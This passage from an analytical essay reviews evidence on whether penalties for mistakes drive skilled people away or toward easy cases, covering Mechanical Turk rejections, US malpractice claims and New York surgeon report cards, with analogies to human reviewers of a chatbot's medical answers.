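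The acceptance table does contain one comparison closer to a real increase in a penalty. Two of the penalty versions had a basic pay of $3.50, but one deducted $1.50 for an error and the other $3. Acceptance was 61 per cent with the smaller deduction and 51 per cent with the larger one. So the size of the deduction did matter to workers, but these figures can't show whether the larger one put off good typists or bad ones.

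Fairness was not in question, because chance decided which string counted and the requester was a university researcher who had already paid everyone promptly for the first job. The second job was also a single task, so nobody had to decide whether to stay after a penalty. De Quidt suggests that the appeal of high basic pay may wear off in longer jobs, and that people who took the job because of it might then quit.

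### Avoiding requesters who reject unfairly

When Mechanical Turk workers talk about penalties, they mostly complain about unfair ones. McInnis and colleagues analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers had posted about the platform's terms, and 437 of the comments were about rejection. The workers accepted that requesters should be able to reject careless or dishonest work, but they described seven sources of risk that made rejection seem unfair.

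| Source of risk | What workers described |
|---|---|
| Faults in the task | A requester rejected a survey because of an "old code", though the worker had entered the code the survey gave out |
| Unclear standards | Requesters gave no reason, or only a vague one such as "invalid" |
| No proper way to dispute a rejection | Requesters didn't answer messages |
| Too little information about requesters | Workers had to search their own records to find out who had paid them before |
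| New or unfamiliar requesters | One requester admitted not knowing what he was doing, but let the rejection stand |
| Poor return for the time | A task could take 25 minutes and then earn nothing because of a simple slip |
| Putting efficiency before quality | Workers learned to do just enough to avoid rejection |

The first five items have little to do with how accurate a worker is. A skilled worker is as likely as anyone to meet a broken survey or a requester who never replies, and these conditions produce false sanctions. The last item is an unwelcome incentive effect. One worker used a character counter to make sure an answer exceeded the minimum length, which protects against rejection without improving the answer.

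Workers responded by avoiding requesters they didn't know and by choosing short, simple tasks with clear standards. They also warned each other about bad requesters. Many of them stayed on the platform but left particular requesters, which is easy when they can quickly find another task. Avoiding unfamiliar requesters hurts honest new ones, because workers can't tell them apart from dishonest ones who have opened a new account to shed a bad reputation.

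These comments can't show who leaves because of rejections. McInnis and colleagues recruited people who were still working on Mechanical Turk, so they missed anyone who had already quit over rejections. They had no measure of ability, and a worker who complains of an unfair rejection may have done bad work without realising it. The number of comments is also a poor guide to how common the problem is. The researchers had divided the terms into eight topics for discussion, and 303 of the 437 comments came from two of them, rejection without pay and who owns rejected work.

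The comments do explain what workers fear, and the researchers saw how quickly workers react. A programming error broke one of their own tasks, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The researchers' ratings on Turkopticon, a website where workers rate requesters, plummeted. They took the task down and replied to everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before the error.

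In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov used Turkopticon to test whether a requester's reputation affects who will work for it. They set up 36 requesters on Mechanical Turk and gave each one 8 to 12 good ratings, 8 to 12 bad ratings, or none. The well-rated requesters recruited workers about 50 per cent faster than the unrated ones and twice as fast as the badly rated ones. Using an earlier estimate of how workers respond to pay, they calculate that a badly rated requester would have to offer almost three times as much to recruit as quickly as a well-rated one.

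To check that the ratings were informative, Benson and colleagues had one research assistant choose real tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings. A second assistant did the tasks without knowing the ratings, so the ratings could not affect the assistant's effort. The promised pay per task was about the same for all three groups, but the assistant earned 40 per cent more per hour from well-rated requesters, whose tasks took less time and who were less likely to reject the work. This is good evidence that some requesters reject more work than others for reasons other than the worker's effort, though the tasks from requesters who rejected more may also have been harder to do correctly.

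So a reputation for treating workers badly, which includes rejecting their work, does reduce the supply of labour, but it is less clear that it reduces the supply of skilled labour in particular. In the first experiment, the well-rated requesters recruited faster with no loss of quality. If bad ratings had mainly driven away the best workers, the badly rated requesters would probably have received worse work. This is only moderate evidence against adverse selection, because people who take a job from a requester known for rejections may work more carefully to avoid one, which could hide a loss of skill. Turkopticon ratings also cover pay, speed of payment and communication, so workers may have been avoiding low pay as much as unfair rejection.

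Whether workers avoid unfair requesters depends on their knowledge as well as their skill. When Turkopticon's servers crashed, workers moved from well-rated requesters who were not widely known to well-rated ones who were. Badly rated requesters were little affected. Benson and colleagues infer that those requesters had been relying on workers who didn't check the ratings, and estimate that about 55 per cent of workers looking for tasks used Turkopticon. Many skilled workers may therefore accept jobs from unfair requesters because they haven't seen the ratings, while less skilled but better-informed workers stay away.

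### When rejection favours the able

Hu and Zhao, in *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, view rejection much more favorably than the workers did. In their model, a requester recruits *n* workers, pays *w* to each of the *m* who submit the best work, and rejects the rest. Each worker has an ability *s* between 0 and a maximum *S*, with all values equally likely. Producing work of quality *q* takes *q/s* effort, so abler workers need less effort to reach the same quality. Workers know their own ability but not one another's.

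Suppose there are many workers, and let *π* = *m/n* be the share of submissions that the requester accepts. Everyone with an ability above *S*(1 − *π*) submits work of quality *wS*(1 − *π*), and everyone below that level makes no effort. For a worker exactly at the cut-off, the burden of the effort cancels out the payment, leaving no gain. Abler workers gain because they can produce the same quality with less effort.

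Suppose the payment and the maximum ability are both 1 and the requester accepts 70 per cent of submissions. The most able 70 per cent of workers then submit work of quality 0.3. This takes the most able worker 0.3 in effort and leaves her with a gain of 0.7. A worker with half her ability needs 0.6 and gains 0.4. Rejection therefore rewards ability, and Hu and Zhao find that workers as a group are better off with it than without it.

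The result assumes that the requester can rank submissions correctly. A worker in the model gets paid if and only if her work is among the best *m*. The model leaves out broken surveys and clients who mistake a subtle correction for an error. Workers also have no outside options, and a worker whose submission is rejected loses only the effort she put into it. Each rejection harms the platform's reputation in the model, but not the worker's.

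Now suppose the ranking is less reliable, so that the requester mistakenly rejects a fifth of the good submissions, while the standard stays at 0.3. The ablest worker now expects to gain 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the worker with half her ability expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If they could gain 0.6 and 0.1 elsewhere, both would take the job under perfect ranking, but now only the weaker one does. If each could gain 0.3 elsewhere, only the abler one would take it. So mistaken rejections can drive out abler workers in this example, but only because they also have better alternatives.

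The claim that workers gain overall also needs some caution. Hu and Zhao compare rejection with a market in which requesters accept everything. In their model, workers in that market make no effort and requesters pay nothing, so almost any arrangement would look good by comparison. Real crowdworkers often work honestly for flat pay. De Quidt paid 1,465 people $3 each for the first typing job regardless of accuracy, and he excluded only nine for getting every string wrong.

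If accurate ranking makes rejection favour able workers, platforms have a reason to make rejections more accurate. Gaikwad and colleagues built a system called Boomerang to do this by making people bear the consequences of their own ratings. A requester who rates a worker highly gives that worker early access to the requester's next tasks, so a requester who praises bad work out of politeness will get more of it. Similarly, tasks from requesters a worker rates highly appear at the top of that worker's task list.

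Boomerang also shows each worker how often a requester rejects people with similar ratings. Requesters who reject good work will then put off good workers in particular, and those who accept everything will attract bad ones. Workers could not tell from an overall rejection rate whether a requester who rejects 10 per cent of all work is rejecting only the worst tenth or choosing at random.

In field experiments, Gaikwad and colleagues found that Boomerang brought ratings closer to people's private opinions. Workers responded to the rejection rates they saw, and requesters who knew this accepted and rejected work more accurately. These results make it more plausible that a platform could approach the conditions of Hu and Zhao's model, though better incentives won't help requesters who can't recognise a good answer.

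Researchers could adapt de Quidt's design to test directly whether unfair rejection drives away the best crowdworkers. The second job would come from requesters who differed only in how much correct work they rejected, say none, 5 per cent or 20 per cent, and workers would know the rate before deciding whether to accept. If unfair rejection causes adverse selection, the workers who accept should be less accurate at higher rejection rates, and the drop should be largest where accurate workers have the best alternatives. Researchers could also offer more work after the first rejections to see who stays, and reimburse the workers at the end.

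## Leaving the job: malpractice claims and surgeon ratings

A doctor who quits over malpractice law gives up much more than a crowdworker who quits over a requester's penalties, because the doctor has trained for years for one kind of work and the crowdworker can find another task in minutes. American records let researchers follow doctors for years after a penalty and see who is still practising. Like overseers, doctors make expert judgements that can look wrong afterwards, and they can suffer for them whether or not they were at fault. Most doctors aren't overseers themselves, though, because they treat patients rather than check other people's work.

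### What a claim costs once insurance has paid

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that a doctor owed her care, fell short of professional standards and so caused an injury that the law can compensate. Studdert et al. (2019) found that payments to patients between 2003 and 2015 averaged about $356,000. The doctor seldom pays any of this. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) explain in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* that nearly all doctors carry malpractice insurance, that premiums have traditionally not depended on a doctor's own malpractice record, and that hospitals typically pay the premiums of doctors who work there.

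Insurance doesn't cover the doctor's time, reputation or distress. A claim takes up 2.7 to 5 days of her working time on average. Among the Florida emergency doctors Carroll and colleagues studied, the average claim took more than two years to resolve. Insurers must also report payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals have to check before they let a doctor practise there. Patients seem to care less about a doctor's legal record. Smith (2025), in *Does Your Reputation Precede You?*, studied knee and hip replacements in Florida and found that a history of lawsuits made patients about a quarter of a percentage point less likely to choose a surgeon, even if the surgeon had won them.

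So in the break-even formula, *P* is mostly lost time, worry and trouble with employers, and has little to do with the size of the payout. It may not even depend on who wins. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025), a study of Chinese hospitals, found that doctors became more defensive after a lawsuit, to a similar degree whether the hospital won or lost. Doctors reacted far more strongly to a violent assault on a colleague.

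### How loosely claims track negligence

Carroll and colleagues cite older research in which fewer than 2 per cent of patients harmed by negligence pursued a claim. Many of the claims that are made involve no negligence. *Malpractice Reform and the Sorting of New Physicians by Medical Human Capital* (Chatterji, Li and Marschke, 2018) describes the Harvard Medical Practice Study of 1990, which examined medical case files and concluded that the care patients received did not justify most of the judgments that resulted from claims.

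Payment of a malpractice claim is a better sign of negligence than the filing of one. Roughly 70 per cent of claims end without any payment, according to Studdert, and Seabury cites a 2006 study in which a majority of the paid claims appeared to involve negligence. A measure of skill based on claims should therefore count only paid ones, but a doctor deciding whether to stay in medicine has to consider unpaid claims too.

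A hypothetical example shows why negligence and malpractice claims are only loosely linked. Suppose a doctor sees 10,000 patients and negligently injures 100 of them. If 2 per cent of those 100 sue, she faces two claims. If only one in 5,000 of her other patients sues, she faces about two more, so about half the claims against her are false. If she were negligent half as often, she would still face about three claims, only a quarter fewer, because so many of her patients could sue her without good reason.

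Case mix weakens the link further. In the United States, patients sue male doctors more often than female doctors, but Medical Economics (2026) reports that adjusting for age, specialty, type of employment and location removes roughly half of this gap. Men are more likely to work in the surgical specialties that attract lawsuits.

### Do states with lighter liability gain doctors?

Many American states have capped what patients can win for pain and suffering, partly to attract doctors. If liability drives doctors away, a state that adopts a cap should gain doctors.

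Matsa's *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* used counts of doctors by county and specialty from 1970 to 2000 and found that damage caps did not change the supply of doctors for the average resident. Caps did increase the number of specialists in rural areas, perhaps because, as Chatterji and colleagues report, rural doctors bear more litigation costs that insurance doesn't cover. Elsewhere, doctors gained little from caps. Kellogg Insight's article of the same title quotes Matsa's estimate that the average fall in premiums was worth about one patient visit a week.

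Young doctors may respond more. Chatterji and colleagues describe a study by Pesko and colleagues (2017), which found that caps enacted between 2003 and 2006 increased the number of doctors under 35 in high-risk specialties. The study compared states that enacted caps in those years with states that already had them, to avoid counting doctors who moved twice. If a doctor leaves a state without a cap for one with a new cap, comparing those two states counts her as both a loss for the first and a gain for the second. The study found no effect on older doctors, who may have been too settled to move.

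Other studies find that caps on damages have little or no effect on the number of doctors. Paik, Black and Hyman, in *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016), studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Using several methods, they found no increase in the total number of doctors or in the high-risk specialties, except perhaps among plastic surgeons. *The effects of medical malpractice tort reform on physician supply* covers legal changes between 2009 and 2016, including caps that courts struck down, and reports few significant effects.

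Texas has been the most disputed case since 2003, when it capped these damages at $250,000 in most malpractice cases. Seabury notes that Governor Rick Perry credited the reforms with a 57 per cent rise in applications to practise there. *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians*, by surgeons who practised in the state, also reports more doctors relative to the population. Hyman and colleagues (2015) found no effect. A rise after the reforms is weak evidence that they caused it, since Texas may have been attracting doctors anyway.

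Reviewers of this literature disagree too. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, conclude that caps increase the supply of doctors in some circumstances but not all. They treat mixed positive and null results as evidence of an effect in at least some cases, and a hospital association funded their work. *The Impact of "Tort Reform" (Caps) on Physician Location* (2024), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, the Center for Justice & Democracy, cites a book by six malpractice researchers who found that caps hardly affect where doctors practise. Caps probably attract some young doctors in risky specialties and some rural specialists, but if they had a large effect on the total, it should have shown up in the nine-state comparison.

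Liability might deter doctors even if caps had no effect. A cap limits what the insurer pays, which was never the doctor's main worry. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017), in *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply*, point out that researchers have not consistently found fewer lawsuits after caps, and that caps don't seem to change how much risk doctors think they face. After a new cap, a doctor may expect to lose as much time and sleep to lawsuits as before. Studies of caps are therefore a weak test of whether penalties for errors affect who stays.

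### Who leaves after a claim

Studdert's study comes closer to the question because it follows individual doctors. It covers 480,894 doctors aged 35 to 65 who practised in the United States between 2008 and 2015, and links them to 68,956 paid claims from 2003 onwards. Eighty-nine per cent of the doctors had no paid claims. The 2.3 per cent with two or more accounted for 38.9 per cent of the claims.

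Doctors with more claims were more likely to stop practising. After adjustment for age, sex, specialty, workload and state, the odds of leaving medicine in a given year were 9 per cent higher for doctors with one claim than for those with none, and 45 per cent higher for those with five or more. The absolute differences were small, because only about 3.4 doctors in every 100 left each year. If doctors with no claims left at roughly that rate, about 3.7 in every 100 left after one claim and 4.9 after five or more. Of the doctors with five or more claims, 92.8 per cent carried on practising.

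This looks like weak favourable selection, but most of the doctors affected had only one claim. Studdert calls a single claim a weak signal of a quality problem, and repeated paid claims in a short period an important one, according to Stanford University's *Physicians with multiple malpractice claims are more likely to stop practicing*. By the end of the study, 42,109 doctors had one claim and 449 had five or more. By the same rough arithmetic, there were about 120 extra departures a year among doctors with one claim and about 7 among those with five or more. If the claims caused these departures, many of the doctors who left may have been no worse than their colleagues.

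We also don't know how many of these doctors chose to leave. A doctor with several claims may lose her licence, hospital privileges or insurance, but the records show only that she stopped billing Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The data would therefore count good surgeons who resigned in disgust, as the claim about oversight predicts, together with dangerous surgeons whom the sanctions had screened out.

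Doctors with five or more claims who stayed in medicine had more than twice the odds of switching to solo practice, where fewer colleagues can notice mistakes. Michelle Mello, one of Studdert's co-authors, called this the study's most troubling finding for patient safety. The penalty may have pushed some weak doctors into settings where their poor performance was harder to detect.

Carroll and colleagues looked at accusations as well as paid claims. They matched 295 accused Florida emergency doctors with 414 similar doctors who had not been accused, and followed both groups for two years before and after the accusation. The accused doctors then handled 9 per cent fewer emergency department discharges than their peers. They were more likely to leave the hospital where the alleged mistake had happened, but they didn't give up emergency work in the state. This is consistent with Studdert's result,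 because one extra departure a year for every 300 or so accused doctors would be far too few to detect in a sample of this size.

The doctors cut back by similar amounts whether the accuser won money or dropped the case, and doctors with several accusations reacted no more strongly than doctors with one. This suggests that the penalty reduces the supply of labour without separating good doctors from bad ones well. If doctors react the same way whether or not they did anything wrong, then who cuts back depends on whom patients accuse, which is only loosely related to skill. However, the Florida records leave out accusations that insurers resolved for less than $5,000, so they could miss a weaker reaction to the flimsiest ones.

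### Surgeons with bad ratings

In New York, the sanction was publicity, based on surgeons' results rather than patients' willingness to sue. The state publishes report cards on heart bypass surgery that show each surgeon's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Jha and Epstein (2006) studied the ratings from 1989 to 2002, when 168 surgeons performed the operation in the state. According to MDedge's summary of the study, *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*, patients did not switch to better hospitals, but poorly rated surgeons were much more likely to stop operating.

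About 20 per cent of the surgeons in the worst-rated quarter quit within two years, according to California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*, a summary of a newspaper column. California Healthline gives 5 per cent for the best-rated quarter, while MDedge gives 5 per cent for the other three quarters combined. On either version, the worst-rated surgeons were about four times as likely to quit as the surgeons they were compared with.

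This is the clearest case of favourable selection in medicine, because the ratings contain information about skill. Patients of the top tenth of surgeons had an adjusted death rate of 1.58 per cent, compared with 3.20 per cent for patients of the bottom tenth. Chatterji and colleagues note that a surgeon's past performance in Jha and Epstein's data also predicted later death rates, which it wouldn't do if the ratings reflected only luck.

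Luck still matters a good deal for any one surgeon. Suppose an average surgeon performs 300 bypasses over three years and each patient has a 2 per cent chance of dying. She should expect six deaths, but there is about a 15 per cent chance of nine or more. That would give her a death rate of at least 3 per cent and put her close to the worst tenth. Adjusting for patients' illnesses can't remove this kind of noise, and it can't fully allow for risks that nobody recorded. (Surgeons who fear a bad rating may also turn away very sick patients.)

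The ratings may not have caused all the departures. The 31 surgeons who left had a median age of 61, so many were probably near retirement. Of the 18 who answered questions about why they had stopped, 10 said that the report card had not influenced them. Those 10 may have been protecting their pride. But even without published ratings, weak surgeons could leave at higher rates because their hospitals notice the deaths. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of the 31. Nine had retired, seven had moved to jobs without patients, and nine were still performing bypasses outside New York. The departure of those last nine may have helped patients in New York but harmed patients in other states.

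### Telling selection from carelessness

Seabury's finding that states with lighter liability have riskier doctors could have two causes. Risky doctors may choose those states, or ordinary doctors may become careless once they work there. Seabury tells these apart by looking at where doctors used to practise. If lighter liability only makes doctors careless, their past locations shouldn't matter. A doctor who has just moved to a lenient state should be as risky as one who was always there, and a doctor who has left should be no riskier than one who always worked under strict liability.

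The data cover 129,990 doctors with at least one malpractice payment between 1990 and 2008. A doctor appears in them only when someone pays a claim, so Seabury compared each doctor's state at the first and second claims and then checked whether a third claim followed. In the table, lenient states have at least six of ten common reforms, and the comparison group is doctors who were in stricter states both times.

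| State at first and second claims | Chance of a third claim if leniency only causes carelessness | What Seabury found |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient both times | Higher | 5.0 points higher |
| Stricter, then lenient | Higher by the same amount | 0.2 points lower |
| Lenient, then stricter | No different | 6.3 points lower |

Carelessness alone can't explain these results. The standard error for doctors who moved to a lenient state implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.4 points lower to 2.0 points higher, which excludes a rise of 5 points. But the results don't quite fit selection either. If a claim led risky doctors to move to lenient states, the new arrivals should have been unusually risky, and they weren't. Seabury suggests that risky doctors settle in lenient states early in their careers, before anyone has made a claim against them. Studdert's results fit this, because doctors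 with many claims were no more likely than others to relocate. Still, only about 6 per cent of the doctors in Seabury's data changed states between their first and second claims, so the evidence about movers comes from a small and perhaps unusual group.

Chatterji and colleagues describe a study by Lieber (2014) that isolates selection in another way, by looking at what happened in a state when its neighbour adopted a cap. The state's own law hadn't changed, so its doctors had no new reason to be careless. The number of doctors fell by 4 per cent, and so did the malpractice rate. If that is a rate per doctor, the doctors who left must have had about twice as many claims as average. If it is a rate per resident, they had only an average number, and the rate fell merely because there were fewer doctors. Lieber's conclusion that malpractice-prone doctors were the ones who moved follows only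 if the rate is per doctor, or something close to it.

Both studies suggest that strict liability keeps away doctors who expect many claims. That selection is favourable if claims reflect poor skill, but they can also reflect a surgeon's willingness to accept very sick patients. Such a surgeon has the same reason to prefer a lenient state. Seabury's theoretical model allows for this by letting high-risk care mean either negligence or a willingness to take high-risk patients. Moving between states also differs from leaving a profession. Seabury points out that if every state adopted the same reforms, doctors would gain nothing by moving and the overall risk to patients might not change.

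### Changing what counts as an error

A cap on damages reduces the penalty for an error, while the legal standard of care determines which judgements count as errors. Frakes and colleagues compare this to the difference between changing the fine for speeding and changing the speed limit.

American courts used to judge a doctor by what other doctors in the same area usually did. Between 1977 and 2005, 16 states replaced this rule with a national standard. In counties where doctors had rarely operated, courts would now expect more surgery, so the legal risk fell for surgeons and rose for cautious physicians. Surgeons' share of all doctors in those counties rose by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 27 per cent across the counties studied. The rise was nearly three times as large in rural counties.

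In counties where doctors had operated often, the national standard made it easier to defend operating less. Doctors there performed fewer operations, but surgeons didn't leave. Frakes and colleagues suggest that a surgeon can cut back on operations more easily than another kind of doctor can start performing them. A change in the standard can therefore attract newcomers to one place without driving anyone out of another.

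This sorting happened because courts had redefined the right answer, which changed each doctor's expected number of sanctions, the denominator of the break-even formula. It wasn't sorting by skill, since a surgeon isn't a better doctor than a physician who prefers to treat the same disease with drugs. The same could happen to reviewers of a chatbot's medical advice. If the client's answer key favours early surgery, reviewers who agree with it will receive fewer sanctions and have more reason to stay, even if the reviewers who disagree are just as accurate about what helps patients.

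### New doctors and those who never start

People with established careers may be the least likely to respond to a penalty. Chatterji and colleagues studied doctors choosing their first job, using surveys of those who finished hospital training in New York State between 1998 and 2017. They compared how strongly wages and caps on malpractice damages predicted where these doctors went, and estimated that the doctors would give up about $11 an hour on average, or 13 per cent of the mean wage, to practise in a state with a cap.

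Doctors from less selective medical schools or lower-ranked training hospitals would give up $18 to $24 an hour more in pay than their peers. In another version of the paper, with data up to 2016, the difference was $27 to $28 an hour for graduates of foreign medical schools and doctors who trained outside high-ranked hospitals. Doctors earned these credentials before their first jobs, so the comparison doesn't use sanctions to judge the quality of the doctors sanctioned. The results suggest that strict states attract better-trained doctors, or at least put them off less.

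The model implies that about 28 per cent of doctors would rather work in a state without a cap, where liability is stricter, although it estimates the spread of preferences imprecisely. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that a clean record is more impressive where patients can easily sue, and that stricter states may have to pay doctors more, which would appeal most to those who expect few claims.

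However, credentials are an imperfect measure of skill. Chatterji and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Doyle and colleagues (2010), in which patients were effectively assigned at random to doctors from a prestigious medical school or a much lower-ranked one. The prestigious teams spent up to 25 per cent less, but their patients' health was no better. Chatterji and colleagues also found no difference in preferences for caps when they compared doctors by years of training or by the share of their programme's graduates who passed specialist examinations.

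Everyone in these studies had already become a doctor. A surgeon who earns $400,000 a year and could earn $150,000 outside medicine would lose $250,000 a year by quitting, so only an enormous expected penalty would make her leave. At twenty, the same person may have been almost indifferent between medicine and law, and a modest fear of lawsuits could have been enough to make her choose law. Able students probably have the best alternatives, so adverse selection may be more likely at that stage than at any later one. Chatterji and colleagues cite survey evidence that concern about malpractice influences which specialty doctors choose, which is some sign that such fears matter early on. But the studies have no records of students who chose law because of malpractice suits, or of their grades.

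## Staying but avoiding hard cases

Task avoidance means staying in a job while refusing the cases most likely to bring a sanction. A surgeon who fears a bad rating, for example, can keep operating but turn away the patients most likely to die. She gives up much less than she would by quitting, as some surgeons in New York did, because she keeps her income and continues to use her training. A penalty too small to make anyone resign may therefore still change which cases people accept. Crowdworkers who stick to short, simple tasks make the same choice.

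Suppose an expert and a novice review a chatbot's medical answers, and there are 100 hard cases and 100 easy ones each month. The expert misjudges 12 per cent of the hard cases and 1 per cent of the easy ones, while the novice misjudges 40 per cent and 4 per cent.

| Who judges what | Errors on hard cases | Errors on easy cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert takes the hard cases and the novice the easy ones | 12 | 4 | 16 |
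| They swap | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| The expert resigns and a second novice takes the hard cases | 40 | 4 | 44 |

Swapping the expert's hard cases for easy ones adds 25 errors a month, while her resignation would add 28. Her employer therefore loses about nine-tenths of the benefit of employing her but still pays her salary. Her own error rate falls from 12 per cent to 1 per cent, so her record makes it look as if she has improved.

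Avoiding hard cases can also improve oversight. If the novice had been judging the hard cases and then handed them to the expert, errors would fall from 41 to 16. The effect depends on who avoids the hard cases and whether someone better at judging them takes over.

### Report cards and the sickest patients

Almost all the research on how public ratings affect which cases doctors accept concerns heart patients (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues 2017, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*). The best-known study, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues 2003), covers the report cards on bypass surgery that New York introduced in December 1990 and Pennsylvania in November 1992. It compares changes in the treatment of elderly patients in those two states between 1987 and 1994 with changes in the rest of the country.

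The death rate after surgery would be misleading on its own, because it falls if surgeons stop accepting the sickest patients, even if nobody operates any better. So Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, about 13 per cent of whom had a bypass within a year. Hospitals have little say over who these patients are, because a heart attack is an emergency.

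Bypass patients in the two states with report cards became 3.7 to 5.3 per cent healthier relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had received in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group did not become healthier, so the change seems to have come from surgeons' choice of patients. The chance of a bypass after a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, but only among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before. They also had fewer angioplasties, in which a cardiologist widens the artery from inside, even though the report cards covered only bypasses.

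These sicker patients did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a percentage point. Deaths among them increased in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Healthier patients gained slightly, and spending rose for both groups. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypasses, as earlier researchers had done, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards appeared to save lives because this narrower analysis left out the patients who had lost access to treatment.

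Only two states adopted these report cards, so something else that happened there could explain part of the difference. The pattern of fewer operations and worse outcomes for sick patients held when the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison. Critics have also objected to judging illness by past hospital spending. Some of them had helped design New York's system, but their objection is reasonable, because a patient can be gravely ill without having been in hospital the year before.

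Clinical records, however, suggest that surgeons kept operating on high-risk patients. Shahian and colleagues report that the number of New York bypass patients with a predicted death rate of at least 7.5 per cent rose by 73 per cent between 1990 and 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11 per cent. Surgeons who expected to be rated may have recorded their patients' illnesses more thoroughly, which would make the same patients look sicker. But the share of New York's elderly bypass patients who went to another state for surgery also fell over this period. It should have risen if New York surgeons were turning many people away.

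Shahian and colleagues conclude that the evidence of avoidance is much stronger for angioplasty than for surgery. One study they describe compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published angioplasty results, with patients in six north-eastern states that did not. The odds of receiving an angioplasty were 19 per cent lower in the two reporting states, and the odds of dying in hospital were 21 per cent higher. Yet among patients who had the procedure, the odds of dying were 29 per cent lower in the reporting states. Dranove and colleagues found the same pattern. Another study, of a different group of states, found that overall deaths from heart attacks were similar with and without public reporting.

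### Bad luck and risk adjustment

Rating agencies adjust for risk to try to protect surgeons who take sick patients. Zhang (2011) explains New York's method in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* The state uses each patient's recorded illnesses to predict their chance of dying, and adds up these predictions to get a surgeon's expected deaths. It divides the surgeon's actual deaths by the expected deaths and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate. If the statewide rate is 3 per cent, a surgeon with six actual deaths and eight expected deaths gets a rating of 2.25 per cent.

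Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons might still avoid sick patients. One is that a surgeon can see things the records leave out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Another is that a weak surgeon can look as good as better ones by treating healthy patients, whose outcomes probably depend less on skill.

The last reason applies even if the predictions are right on average. Sicker patients' outcomes vary more around the predictions, so operating on them exposes a surgeon to more bad luck. She may be just as likely to have good luck, but a few unexpected deaths that put her at the bottom of the rankings can hurt her more than a few unexpected survivals help.

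Suppose two equally skilled surgeons each operate on 100 patients. Each of the first surgeon's patients has a 1 per cent chance of dying, and each of the second's has a 10 per cent chance. If their hospital predicts these risks correctly, it will expect one death for the first surgeon and ten for the second. The chance of at least four more deaths than expected is about 0.3 per cent for the first surgeon and 12 per cent for the second. If the hospital penalises surgeons for four or more excess deaths, the second surgeon is about 36 times as likely to be penalised because of bad luck.

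New York's formula reverses this result because it divides by expected deaths. The first surgeon has about a 26 per cent chance of at least two deaths, enough for a rating at least twice the state average, while the second has about a 0.2 per cent chance of the 20 or more deaths that would give the same rating. Under this formula, the risk of a bad rating through luck alone gives surgeons a reason to accept sick patients. The state also publishes a margin of error for each rating, which gives the first surgeon some protection.

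The second surgeon has more to fear from predictions that are wrong in the same direction for many of her patients. If these patients are frailer than their records show and their true risk is 15 per cent, she should expect 15 deaths and a rating 50 per cent above the state average, even though she is as skilled as her colleague. Treating more of these patients won't bring her rating down.

Many surgeons may not know which of these dangers they face. *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack et al., 1999) surveyed New York's heart surgeons and found that 60 per cent of respondents picked the wrong description of the state's statistical method. Shahian and colleagues think distrust of risk adjustment is the root cause of avoidance. If so, improving the formula won't help much unless surgeons trust it.

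### Hospitals that lost their healthier patients

By contrast, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found no fall in the number of high-risk patients at New York hospitals after the state first flagged them for high mortality. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* compares hospitals within the state from 1991 to 1999. In the year after it was first flagged, a hospital performed about five fewer bypasses a month, when the average hospital performed about 50, but it lost only patients with below-average risk. If surgeons there were protecting their ratings by refusing high-risk patients, the number of those patients should have fallen.

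The most likely explanation is that healthier patients, or the cardiologists who referred them, chose other hospitals. This fits poorly with Jha and Epstein's finding that ratings in New York did not affect hospitals' market shares. But the loss that Cutler and colleagues measured was clear only in the first year, so it might not show up in a study of longer-term market shares.

The flagged hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year after the flag, from an average of 3.8 per cent before it, and stayed lower for two more years. The hospitals may have worked harder to win patients back, or their weakest surgeons may have stopped operating. Some of the improvement was probably luck, because hospitals are more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad year and tend to do better afterwards whatever they do.

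These results don't refute Dranove and colleagues, because every hospital in the study was already subject to report cards. If all of New York's surgeons had become equally cautious, comparing the hospitals with one another would not reveal it. The results do show that a bad rating doesn't always lead a hospital to give up its hard cases. Here, bad ratings left the worst-rated hospitals with a sicker mix of patients, which is also undesirable.

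Shahian and colleagues describe a study in which California's high-mortality hospitals did the opposite, operating on healthier patients after the state published ratings. Their patients' expected death rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The average risk of bypass patients across the state stayed the same, so the sicker patients may have gone to better hospitals instead.

### Giving up risky procedures

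Doctors can also avoid lawsuits by dropping a type of work. *Effects of a Malpractice Crisis on Specialist Supply and Patient Access* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues) reports a survey of Pennsylvania specialists in six fields, including surgery, obstetrics and radiology, when malpractice insurance costs rose sharply in the early 2000s. Of the 824 who replied, 42 per cent said they had already reduced or eliminated high-risk parts of their practice, and 50 per cent said they were likely to do so in the next two years. Only 7 per cent said they would definitely retire in that time because of liability costs, and 4 per cent said they would definitely move some or all of their practice out of state. If these answers are even roughly right, studies that count only departures miss most of the response to liability costs.

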